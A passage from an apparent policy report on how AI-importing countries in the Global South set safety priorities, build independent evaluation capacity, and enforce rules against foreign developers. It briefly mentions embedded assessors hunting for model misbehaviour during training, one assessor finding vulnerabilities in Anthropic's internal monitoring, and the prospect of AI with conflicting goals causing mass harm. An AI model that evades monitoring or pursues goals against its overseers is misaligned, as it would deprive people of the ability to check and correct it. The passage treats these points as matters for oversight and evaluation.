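Several of these explanations could be true at once. They may also explain different things, because a government can write a lot about safety without mentioning severe risks.

### Equal risks, unequal returns

A simple model shows how two governments can agree about the risks and still spend differently. The value of spending on a risk is the probability of the harm, times the loss it would cause, times the share of the risk that the spending removes. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates.

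| | Election deepfakes | Catastrophic cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 2% |
| Loss if it happens | $200 million | $5 billion |
| Expected loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Share removed by $1 million, acting alone | 10% | 0.1% |
| Loss prevented, acting alone | $10 million | $0.1 million |
| Share removed by $1 million, with joint action | 10% | 5% |
| Loss prevented, with joint action | $10 million | $5 million |

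Deepfakes and the cyberattack cause equal expected losses, but a government acting alone can do far more about deepfakes, for example by training election officials and agreeing on removal procedures with platforms. Spending $1 million on deepfakes prevents $10 million in losses, while spending the same amount on the cyberattack prevents only $100,000.

A bigger budget would not change this, because a rich government with equally little influence over developers would get the same poor return. Greater alarm would matter more, since the spending would break even once the government put the probability of an attack at 20%. But even if the government were certain of an attack, its million dollars would prevent only $5 million in losses, and deepfakes would still be the higher priority.

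Joint action makes spending to reduce the risk of cyberattacks worth five times its cost, but it also tempts each country to let others pay. Suppose 50 countries each face $100 million in expected losses, and each spends $1 million, which reduces the shared risk by 0.1%. Together they reduce it by 5%, so every country avoids $5 million in expected losses. A country that drops out saves $1 million and loses only $100,000 of protection. Joint action therefore needs some form of commitment, even among governments that agree about the danger.

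The model treats a $5 billion loss as exactly 25 times as bad as a $200 million one. For a small state that can't easily borrow to rebuild, the larger loss could be much worse than that, which is a reason to spend more on catastrophic risks than the calculation implies.

### Resources and the Fudan typology

Iluobe and Selvan discuss the idea that AI safety is a luxury good, which governments pursue only after meeting more basic needs. They cite the businessman Tony Elumelu for the view that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while it lacks electricity. They think scarcity explains only part of the difference in priorities, because disinformation and the misuse of surveillance are already present and governments can't put off dealing with them until their countries are richer.

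*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, makes a broader version of the argument. It treats capability as the main explanation for how countries govern AI. Capability here means infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skills, and regulatory institutions. It limits what a government can do, and the government's goals determine which of the remaining options it chooses. The report derives four types of country from these two factors.

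| Type | Examples | Capability | Typical approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal | Low to medium | Use AI for farming, health and education; avoid costly compliance rules |
| Rule-balancing | Malaysia, Indonesia, Vietnam | Medium | Keep options open through regional soft law |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Medium-high | Build national computing power and write their own rules |
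| External-embedding | Pacific island and Caribbean states | Weak | Adopt templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies |

The indicators that Cai and Guan publish do not fit their country groups neatly. Mexico ranks 77th on the Oxford Insights index of government readiness for AI, behind Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but Cai and Guan place it in the most capable group. They place Uruguay, which ranks 55th, in the least capable group. A global innovation index separates the groups better, but it still ranks Uruguay ahead of Egypt and South Africa, which both count as sovereignty-shaping. Vietnam is also a poor example of a country that relies on soft law, since it has a binding AI law.

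Cai and Guan accept that equally capable states may adopt entirely different strategies. Their typology usefully describes the Global South's variety, but the claim that capability comes first is hard to refute if goals can explain every exception.

Capability does not predict which African strategies emphasise safety. Seven countries have both a readiness rank and a safety score from Iluobe and Selvan. Egypt has the best rank of the seven, 52nd, but a low safety score, while Nigeria ranks 70th and has a high one. Kenya, Rwanda and Ghana all scored above South Africa, which is better prepared than any of them. Only Senegal, ranked 96th with a low score, clearly fits the prediction that less prepared countries emphasise safety less. Seven countries are too few to settle the matter, but Rwanda stands out because it became the first African country to adopt a dedicated AI policy, in 2023, even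 though only about 32% of its people are online and it has around three data centres.

Capability better explains attention to severe risks in Asia. India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea all have public institutes that work on AI safety, and India includes loss of control in its list of risks. Vietnam, which ranks 18 places below India for readiness, barely addresses severe risks in its law. India has a lower income per person than Vietnam, so technical expertise probably matters more than wealth here.

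### Stricter bills in countries with smaller industries

Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted the most demanding duties for AI providers outside the EU, while countries with more developed AI industries tend to prefer voluntary rules. This is almost the reverse of what a simple resource explanation would also predict, that poorer countries draft less demanding laws. They ask whether countries with larger AI industries regulate less ambitiously, but say that their study cannot answer the question.

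A country with few AI developers might find a strict bill easier to propose, because it has fewer companies to oppose the bill and most of the direct costs would fall on foreigners. Drafting a bill also takes fewer resources than enforcing it, so limited capability may restrict what a state can enforce much more than what it can draft. Part of Cai and Guan's account could therefore still hold. They expect countries such as Kenya and Nigeria to resist costly compliance rules, which the bills contradict, but they also name weak implementation as a main danger for this group.

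However, the evidence for an inverse relation is fairly weak:

- **The bills are not law.** None of the four had passed by the end of July 2026, and legislators may still weaken them.
- **The bills may be less complete than they seem.** Schwab and colleagues describe all four as combining risk assessment, evaluation and incident reporting. Elsewhere, however, they record no duty to report serious incidents in Chile or Nigeria.
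- **The ranking does not measure AI industry.** Three of the four countries are in the lower half of a score that gives equal weight to six areas, including defence, diplomacy and democracy.
- **Other countries don't fit.** South Korea ranks fourth on that score and has a binding law. South Africa has a fairly small AI industry and is the only one of the twenty jurisdictions with no provisions in any of the areas studied.

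A rule's legal status can also be a poor guide to its effect. An interviewee told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". If so, a voluntary guideline in Japan may change behaviour more than a strict bill that never leaves committee in Nigeria.

### Power, exposure and visible victims

Under the model, lack of influence over developers should matter a great deal. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* describes an argument that might appeal to some policymakers in rich countries, that only the few countries producing most advanced AI need to coordinate. An importer that accepts this has little reason to spend its time on severe risks. Importers' rules also fit the explanation, because they mostly apply to banks, hospitals, platforms and other organisations that the state already regulates.

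But Kenya and Nigeria have drafted duties for foreign developers, which a government that believed it had no power would be unlikely to do. The two governments may hope that a law will give them influence they now lack. Governments with market power don't always address severe risks. India and Brazil both have very large markets, but India's guidelines cover loss of control and Brazil's bill does not.

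Exposure to harm is more obviously connected to priorities. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that institutions in the Global North define safety in terms of frontier models and existential risk, while people in the Global South already face automated over-policing and exclusion by biometric systems. This difference in exposure could explain why Latin American bills restrict facial recognition. It is less useful for explaining how governments treat harms that they cause themselves and prefer not to discuss.

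Exposure also gives importers a reason to share some of the laboratories' main concerns. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) describes a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica. The attack cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP, nearly half of what Ireri and colleagues would count as a severe economic loss. If exposure alone determined priorities, small states would probably rank catastrophic cyberattacks near the top.

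The prediction about visible victims holds up best across rich and poor countries. It fits the binding rules on synthetic content in countries as different as India, Vietnam and South Korea. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute studies severe risks, yet Schwab and colleagues found that all of the country's binding provisions on general-purpose AI are in two statutes, one on online safety and the other on crime and policing. Neither imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Deepfakes also often target politicians, as Iluobe and Selvan note, which gives politicians a personal interest in the issue.

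Legal convenience could produce the same pattern. Fraud and images of child abuse were illegal before AI, so a legislature can extend an existing offence instead of creating a new regime. Visible harm is also sometimes not enough to secure legal protection. A worker who loses a job to software is easy to identify, but Brazil's Senate dropped the bill's provisions on mass layoffs after industry objected.

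### Templates, donors and the pace of AI

International templates influence how governments write about AI. Schwab and colleagues found that the twenty jurisdictions they studied use similar terms drawn from a small set of international documents. Cai and Guan expect states with weak institutions to copy one foreign template whole, and stronger states to combine several, as Vietnam did.

Templates have less influence on which risks governments put first. The African Union borrowed from a British paper on frontier AI but left biological weapons off its list. Most importers outside the EU have not adopted the EU's binding duties for developers of the most capable models. Governments seem to choose the parts of a template that suit them.

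Importers' strategies do not feature biological weapons or loss of control, so frontier developers do not seem to pass on their own priorities. Companies more likely encourage governments to see AI as an opportunity, which makes safety look like an obstacle. Iluobe and Selvan cite research showing that large technology firms influence which issues governments prioritize.

Donors encourage both AI adoption and AI safety work. Rwanda's $7.5 million agreement with the Gates Foundation supports AI in health, farming and education, which fits a strategy built around adoption. But Canadian and British development programmes funded the African safety agenda that Segun and colleagues wrote.

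Beliefs about how fast AI will advance are the hardest explanation to test, because governments rarely publish forecasts that researchers can compare. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) expected AI to outperform people at many economically useful tasks within five to ten years. A minister who shares that view has more reason to plan for severe risks now than one who expects only slightly better chatbots.

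People can expect rapid change from AI without fearing it. Stanford HAI reports that more than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to profoundly change their lives within three to five years. These countries are also among the most optimistic about AI. Their governments may think the same way, but a survey of the public can't establish that.

### What the public worries about

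Surveys do not show a simple split between worried producers and relaxed importers. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, with face-to-face interviews in ten of them, including India, Kenya and Nigeria. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. Pew Research Center found that about half were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Greece and Brazil. Concern outweighed excitement everywhere except Israel and South Korea, according to Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI?*

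Brazil is at the other end of the scale on a different question. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm. Nigeria had the highest net share of people who expected AI to benefit society, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The United States and Canada were the most negative.

The two results for Brazil are compatible, because people can expect AI to help society and still feel uneasy about it in their own lives. Across the 32 countries Ipsos (2026) surveyed, people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and the most likely to be excited about it (56%).

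People in emerging economies generally trust AI more, even after researchers account for age and education, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. They are also more likely to think existing safeguards are adequate, so they may put less pressure on their governments. But these attitudes can change. A 2021 poll cited by the Carnegie Endowment found the most distrust in lower-income countries. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness in India rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country surveyed. Many people also have yet to form a settled view. Pew Research Center found that only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI.

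Public concern does not predict regulation well. Nigerians are among the most hopeful about AI, but their government has drafted one of the stricter bills. South Korea has a binding law even though excitement there is at least as common as concern. India, where people are also hopeful, has no AI law.

Public indifference probably doesn't explain why strategies omit loss of control either. Zhang and Johnson list loss of control, job losses and misuse among the most common fears in the Public First poll, though they do not break these fears down by country.

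### The case for giving severe risks more weight

Abungu and colleagues argue that highly capable AI could do more damage in the Global South because many of its societies are already vulnerable. They describe six dangers. Rich countries could automate work they now send abroad. Wars could become deadlier, and dictatorships harder to remove. AI could manipulate people on a scale never seen before and entrench Western culture at the expense of others. AI systems whose goals conflict with human values could cause mass death.

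The high trust in AI found in surveys could make people easier to deceive and manipulate, especially where schooling is limited. Abungu and colleagues note that adult literacy in sub-Saharan Africa was 66% in 2020, compared with 89% worldwide.

In the model, this kind of vulnerability increases the loss from a disaster, but not the share of the risk that one government can remove. Abungu and colleagues concede that domestic measures may be of limited use, because users can get around a national block with a virtual private network and the data centres running an AI model may be abroad. They therefore want governments to form coalitions that press AI companies and Western countries, and to appoint expert groups that study highly capable AI specifically. The model supports the emphasis on coalitions, since joint action makes the spending worthwhile.

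In *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) argue on economic grounds that there is no need to choose between safety and innovation, because people adopt technology they trust and investors prefer predictable rules. Writing with Adan, they cite M-PESA, a Kenyan mobile money service that spread widely because users trusted its security and the institutions behind it. They contrast it with the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated, and which they see as a warning about ignoring local risks.

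These examples show that reliable products and careful planning can pay for themselves. They are weaker evidence that work on biological weapons or loss of control would do the same, since M-PESA's security protected customers from ordinary theft and fraud. The argument from trust is also weaker where trust is already high, as Wiaterek and colleagues acknowledge it is in Global Majority countries.

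Their cybercrime figures come closer to severe risk, but one can't be right. They put Africa's 2021 losses at $4.12 billion, or 10% of GDP. By the African Union's figure for the continent's GDP, $4.12 billion is about 0.1%.

### The reply from opportunity cost

A government that assigns its few AI experts to severe risks takes them away from fraud, faulty medical tools and other harms it could reduce now. Cai and Guan warn that adopting costly compliance rules too early could limit innovation. The South Centre's *AI and the Global South* (2026) recommends flexible rules suited to each country's needs. Farhad similarly favours gradual, local steps that build knowledge and experience, rather than a search for the most comprehensive regulation.

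*The LLM Mirage* goes further and argues that safety policies based on restricting computing power amount to enforced underdevelopment. This is a reasonable complaint about export controls on chips, but it is less convincing about regulatory thresholds such as California's, which no developer in an importing country had reached by July 2026.

In the model, spending on cyberattacks has an opportunity cost even with joint action, because $1 million would still prevent twice as much loss if spent on deepfakes. But the first million usually buys the easiest improvements. If a second million removed only another 4% of the original deepfake risk, it would prevent $4 million in losses, less than the $5 million from joint action on cyberattacks. A government could therefore deal with the cheapest local problems first and then pay its share of a common effort.

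Wiaterek and Perlo propose a similar division of work. Regional bodies such as the African AI Council would pool scientists and speak for their members on catastrophic risks. National researchers would focus on questions that foreign laboratories neglect, such as how safe models are in local languages and how AI affects informal workers. This would keep each country's costs low, but only if enough governments contributed.

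### Is the divide overstated?

Part of the apparent divide comes from comparing different kinds of documents. A laboratory writes its safety framework specifically for severe risks, while a national strategy has to cover schools, jobs, investment and many other topics. A government that gives severe risks one paragraph in its national strategy may still take them seriously.

Schwab and colleagues attribute the differences among their twenty jurisdictions to "institutional starting point rather than disagreement about what matters". On this view, one country acts through its financial regulator and another through a new AI law because those are the tools each has. But Schwab and colleagues searched every jurisdiction for the same four functions, which made similarities easier to find. For example, two countries can both want companies to report serious incidents but mean very different incidents.

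Researchers from producing and importing countries also agree on a good deal. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, they write that coalitions can often address AI risks better than individual companies or countries. They also acknowledge that better technical tools do little by themselves to distribute AI's benefits fairly or to check the power of those who control it, which are the problems many importers care about most.

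The divide is widest over biological weapons and loss of control, which African and Latin American governments hardly mention. But Japan, Singapore and South Korea work on severe risks without hosting a frontier developer, so even here the divide is not strictly between producers and importers. On jobs, the divide may be mostly between the laboratories and everyone else. Zhang and Johnson report that fear of AI replacing office and entry-level workers is especially strong in advanced economies, so a Kenyan minister who puts jobs first may be closer to American public opinion than an American laboratory is.

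## Who can test an imported model

An importing government needs evidence about the models its people use, whatever risks it puts first. To check the imported model behind the Nairobi chatbot, Kenya's health ministry would need access to the model and enough computing power to run the test and score thousands of answers. It would also need questions like the ones patients ask in Kiswahili, and staff who can recognise a dangerous reply. It would have to be free to publish an embarrassing result and able to repeat the test when the developer updates the model.

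*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses a demanding definition of independence because a team can do one good study and then lose the access it needs to check the next version. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their equipment. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and have the backing of a lasting institution.

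### Who designs the test and who controls the equipment

Adan and colleagues call their framework PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. They split power into two parts. Design authority is the power to decide what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and model access a test needs. Access means the terms on which others provide these resources, and adequacy means whether the test is rigorous and suits the place it is meant for. Independence depends largely on who holds the two kinds of authority, which can combine in four ways.

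| | Evaluators control at least some of the infrastructure, or run the models | Others control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators design the test | Constrained independence (Sunbird AI) | Dependent innovation (AfroBench) |
| Others design all or most of it | Execution without design (EU AI Office) | Extractive collaboration (Barcelona ultrasound study) |

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, designed and ran a study of how much recorded speech a model needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. It trained and tested the models and released them openly. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for about 20 hours of processor time. Sunbird could run out of money, but no technology company could stop its work.

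AfroBench tests language models in 64 African languages. Masakhane, an African research community, designed it but ran it on temporary credits from Google and OpenAI. The group therefore has no guarantee that it can test next year's models. By contrast, the EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests in July 2025 that other institutes had designed.

In the Barcelona study, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans from 120 patients, while researchers in Spain designed the model and did all the analysis. The work needed only one ordinary graphics card, so expensive hardware doesn't explain why the African hospitals weren't involved in it. The term "extractive" describes who controlled the study, but it is a harsh word for work that made the model highly accurate on African scans and may still benefit patients.

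### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues found twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025 with enough public documentation to study. They classed four as extractive, five as dependent and three as constrained independence. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on other people's infrastructure never reached more than partial independence.

Only two projects, Sunbird's and SAfriSenti, reached a high level. SAfriSenti is a South African collection of more than 115,000 tweets for testing whether models can recognise sentiment in local languages. Its team had no outside funding and used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers.

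Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern follows partly from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a foundation's grant as under the evaluator's control, but a company's credits as only partly under it. This is why Lelapa AI, a South African company that used free Microsoft credits, scored lower than Sunbird. The distinction is reasonable, since Microsoft could withdraw its credits midway, but a foundation can also decline to renew a grant.

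Neither of the two most independent projects tested a frontier model, which is a bigger limitation for importers. Both worked on narrower tasks with models they could run themselves. They show that African teams can do independent work cheaply, but not that they could independently test a model that stays on a developer's servers.

### Roles in the joint tests

To check whether poverty explains these results, Adan and colleagues also recorded what each member of the international network of safety institutes did in the network's three published joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. Singapore and the United Kingdom have recorded roles in all three tests, and the other eight institutes each have roles in two.

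| Institute | Tests it led | Tests it led or designed new parts of | Tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom (each) | Three | Three | Three |
| Japan and the United States (each) | One | One | One |
| Australia | None | Two | Two |
| France | None | Two | One |
| South Korea | None | One | One |
| EU AI Office | None | None | One |
| Kenya | None | One | None |
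| Canada | None | None | None |

Kenya's role grew between the second and third tests. In February 2025, its institute judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In July, it built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the July test's design without leading the test, Kenya's is the only one with no record of running a model.

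Canada has no record of running models either, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The way the network divides the work also matters, and it may have made some errors harder to correct. In July, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network had no Indian member, and Kenya did not control the scoring tools.

However, the study relies on public documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. The report on the pilot names only its three leaders. Kenya might have run models without anyone recording it, or preferred to specialise in language and task design. Adan and colleagues plan interviews to find out how the institutes agreed on their roles.

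Kenya's capacity is also unclear from the public record. Its institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing power of its own. Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no African country hosted an AI safety institute, so they presumably did not count Kenya's.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

In late 2026, two laboratories gave a few outsiders much deeper access than the joint tests had offered. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

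METR is based in Berkeley, California. Transluce and Goodfire are also American, while Apollo Research began in London. Their staff do this work inside the laboratories, on terms that vary widely. The table draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

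| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request them, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
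| Other limits on publication | No veto | Employees' statements need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |

METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire is to analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Anthropic's lack of a veto is new, as Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under earlier terms that let the company block it, although the company removed nothing.

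Deeper access has already produced useful information. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In its private report, the company called a speedup above two plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not have known that the estimate was so close to two.

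Importing countries can't check most of METR's reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and share its main conclusions, so a foreign ministry gets a credible judgement but must take much of it on trust.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it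 expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December, Nightingale's researchers were warning that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

Funding also affects evaluators' independence. Transluce accepts no payment for its OpenAI pilot. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

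The public bodies METR names as partners are American, British and European. It is unclear whether any government in Africa, Asia or Latin America has comparable access to a laboratory, since such agreements can be private. India's CERT-In got access to a Mythos model in October to find flaws in Indian software. That work doesn't require Anthropic to reveal how it trains or monitors its models.

### Security reasons and tests from outside

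Developers have good reasons to limit inside access. Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, a full account of which could have helped a spy.

Assessors therefore need strong security of their own. According to METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), only researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. A small public institute might struggle to match this. But security and commercial advantage can be hard to separate. Anthropic said its redactions in November removed information that could speed up other AI developers. Withholding that information might make the world safer, but it would also help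 Anthropic commercially.

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run many tests without inside access, such as checking whether it refuses dangerous requests in Hausa, gives correct drug doses in Kiswahili or helps with a local mobile money scam. These tests cover much of what importing governments worry about most. With an open-weight model, evaluators can also study its internal workings and repeat a test for years, as long as they have the hardware.

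Outside tests are better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, using ordinary remote access and a little extra information from Anthropic. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, so METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks. A health ministry can prove that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but it can't show by prompting the model that it would never help to build a weapon. Finding out how a model behaves during training, or when the developer uses it internally, requires access that only the developer can give.

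Researchers can lose even simple access to a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both make researchers reapply for free credits, and none of the programmes that Adan and colleagues examined renews automatically. Paying for access avoids this problem, but models tend to cost more per useful answer in languages with little digital text. Evaluators who send harmful prompts may also lose their accounts or face legal threats.

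### Building independent capacity

An African safety institute could give evaluators permanent jobs and a budget that outlasts a single project. It wouldn't need a laboratory's computing power to start, since Sunbird and SAfriSenti did good work with modest resources. But if it relied on credits from the companies it tested, it would share AfroBench's weakness. Adan and colleagues recommend several years of funding, dedicated computing power and authority over what to test.

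Most African countries could not staff such an institute quickly on their own. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) propose in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* that the Africa AI Council bring existing experts together in a temporary working group to develop a shared position and represent the continent abroad. A permanent task force would then test models in use, and would become a place to share methods as countries built their own teams. They expect this to be faster than waiting for national systems, which could take two years or more.

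Pooling makes particular sense for tests in languages spoken in several countries, such as Kiswahili and Hausa. The council is a more doubtful choice of host. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries, started it mainly to develop Africa's AI economy, and Wiaterek and colleagues expected it to avoid heavy regulation. A council trying to attract technology companies may be reluctant to publish bad test results for their products.

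Civil society groups launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the Delhi summit in February 2026. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, ITS Rio in Brazil and the Global Center for AI Governance. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), the network's five initial projects cover multilingual tests, gender-related harms, public procurement, evaluation methods and health information systems.

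The network could greatly improve what evaluators test. At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that a local phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A model that took the phrase literally could miss an emergency. But the network doesn't by itself give its members secure access to models. Microsoft promised to invest in infrastructure, which would help, though it also sells AI. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, one of the founding institutions, warned that several similar networks were starting at once and should coordinate.

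Guaranteed access for foreign public bodies would address the problem most directly. For future joint tests, Adan and colleagues want each participant to receive model access and computing power directly, lead work on at least one type of harm, and be free to publish separately. They also want access to last several years on written terms, and participants to keep the data and tools they helped build. Kenya's role in July 2025 did not fully meet any of these conditions.

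Developers could grant much of this without revealing secrets. They could give a public institute a protected account for testing released models, with enough credits to retest them after each major update. Inside access is riskier, so a regional body might send a few vetted experts to work under the same rules as METR or Apollo. But a company's promise of access would not be enough by itself. The US order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees from the affected models, and it would presumably have stopped a Kenyan assessor's work on them too.

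## What importing states can enforce against foreign developers

Suppose Kenya passes a law requiring AI developers to tell the health regulator within 72 hours when their models contribute to serious harm. For the law to protect patients who use the Nairobi chatbot, Kenya needs legal authority over a company on another continent. Someone has to report the harm, and the regulator has to show that the model helped cause it. The penalty has to exceed what the company would save by ignoring the law. The company then has to change the model or the way it offers the model.

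Few importers have passed the necessary laws. Schwab and colleagues found 382 provisions on general-purpose AI across the twenty jurisdictions and four areas they studied, of which 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the 85, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions.

### Legal reach, and why duties fall on hospitals and banks

A country can pass a law that covers every developer whose model people use there, but its courts usually can't enforce it unless the developer has an office, a bank account or a representative in their jurisdiction. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a representative in the country. A small importing country can adopt the same requirement, but a company that earns little there may ignore it.

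Most governments rely on existing institutions to oversee AI. Of the 144 public bodies that Schwab and colleagues identified, nearly four in five existed before they took on a role in AI, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. Central banks license banks and health ministries inspect hospitals, so their AI rules apply to the banks and hospitals that deploy it. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's AI guidance is not formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence.

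Among rules for particular sectors, every enforceable provision applies to a system already running inside a supervised organisation, and the few rules that concern a developer's own model are unenforceable. This difference doesn't show up in a simple count of the provisions on evaluation, where 43 fall on deployers and 40 on providers, a group that includes model developers.

Using existing regulators is quick, but their reporting systems were designed for other problems. A chatbot that recommends a wrong dose causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment, so it may not trigger a report under any existing rule.

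### Who has to report an incident

A workable reporting rule specifies whom to tell, what to report, the deadline, and the consequence for a company that doesn't report. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, and only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two are European, and the third covers AI in Brazil's courts. Outside the EU, no provider of a general-purpose model has a binding duty to report a serious incident. A health ministry there will more often learn of an incident from patients, journalists or a company that reports voluntarily.

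Even wealthy countries can have few or no provisions on incident reporting. Australia has 45 provisions on general-purpose AI, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but only two concern incident reporting. Canada, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have no reporting provisions.

A pattern can go unnoticed even when reports are complete. If the Nairobi chatbot harms 200 people in different towns, each hospital might report only one or two cases. Other products built on the same model could be making the same mistake. Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining reports across models and developers in any of the twenty jurisdictions.

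India has chosen not to attach penalties to reports in its planned national database of AI incidents, because fear of punishment could discourage reporting. This makes sense for a hospital that wants to learn from a mistake, but it gives a foreign developer less reason to report something embarrassing.

### Proving that the model was at fault

A wrong dose could come from the imported model, the start-up's instructions to it, or a nurse who misread the answer. The developer holds the records of how it trained and tested the model, and few importers have the access needed to check its claims.

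Only the EU clearly compels a model developer to produce such evidence. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them adversarially, by trying to make them misbehave. Schwab and colleagues state in their summary that no other jurisdiction imposes a binding evaluation duty on a developer, but in their detailed findings they also count Article 30 of South Korea's act as one. Article 30 covers verification and certification, so the inconsistency may be about whether certification counts as evaluation.

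Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The British AI Security Institute, for example, tests the models that companies choose to submit and can't order a company to change them. A government could solve this problem by giving its institute more legal power, without hiring more experts, but that power would still have to be enforceable against companies abroad.

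Bans are also hard to enforce. Schwab and colleagues count 127 prohibitions, of which 90 forbid a use of AI and 24 forbid a capability. Regulators can test for a capability before release, but they can detect a forbidden use only after someone has tried it. More than half of the prohibitions don't specify who should look for violations.

Governments can withhold evidence too. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe how Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match citizens' records. Amnesty could not get access, and published its methods and human rights findings instead.

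### What four bills would add

Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have each drafted binding duties for providers. The table shows what Schwab and colleagues recorded in each bill.

| Bill | What it would add | Main gap in enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Risk assessments before release, accredited auditors, and an AI commissioner with enforcement powers | No duty to report incidents |
| Nigeria | Risk assessments, accredited auditors, and a yearly government report on compliance | No prohibitions and no duty to report incidents |
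| Brazil | Risk assessments, evaluations, and a duty on providers to report serious incidents | Sector regulators have yet to set the reporting deadline |
| Chile | Mandatory risk assessments and evaluations | No duty to report incidents |

Schwab and colleagues say all four bills include incident reporting, but they record a duty to report only in Brazil's. Even if Kenya's bill passed, the developer would not have to tell the health regulator about the wrong doses.

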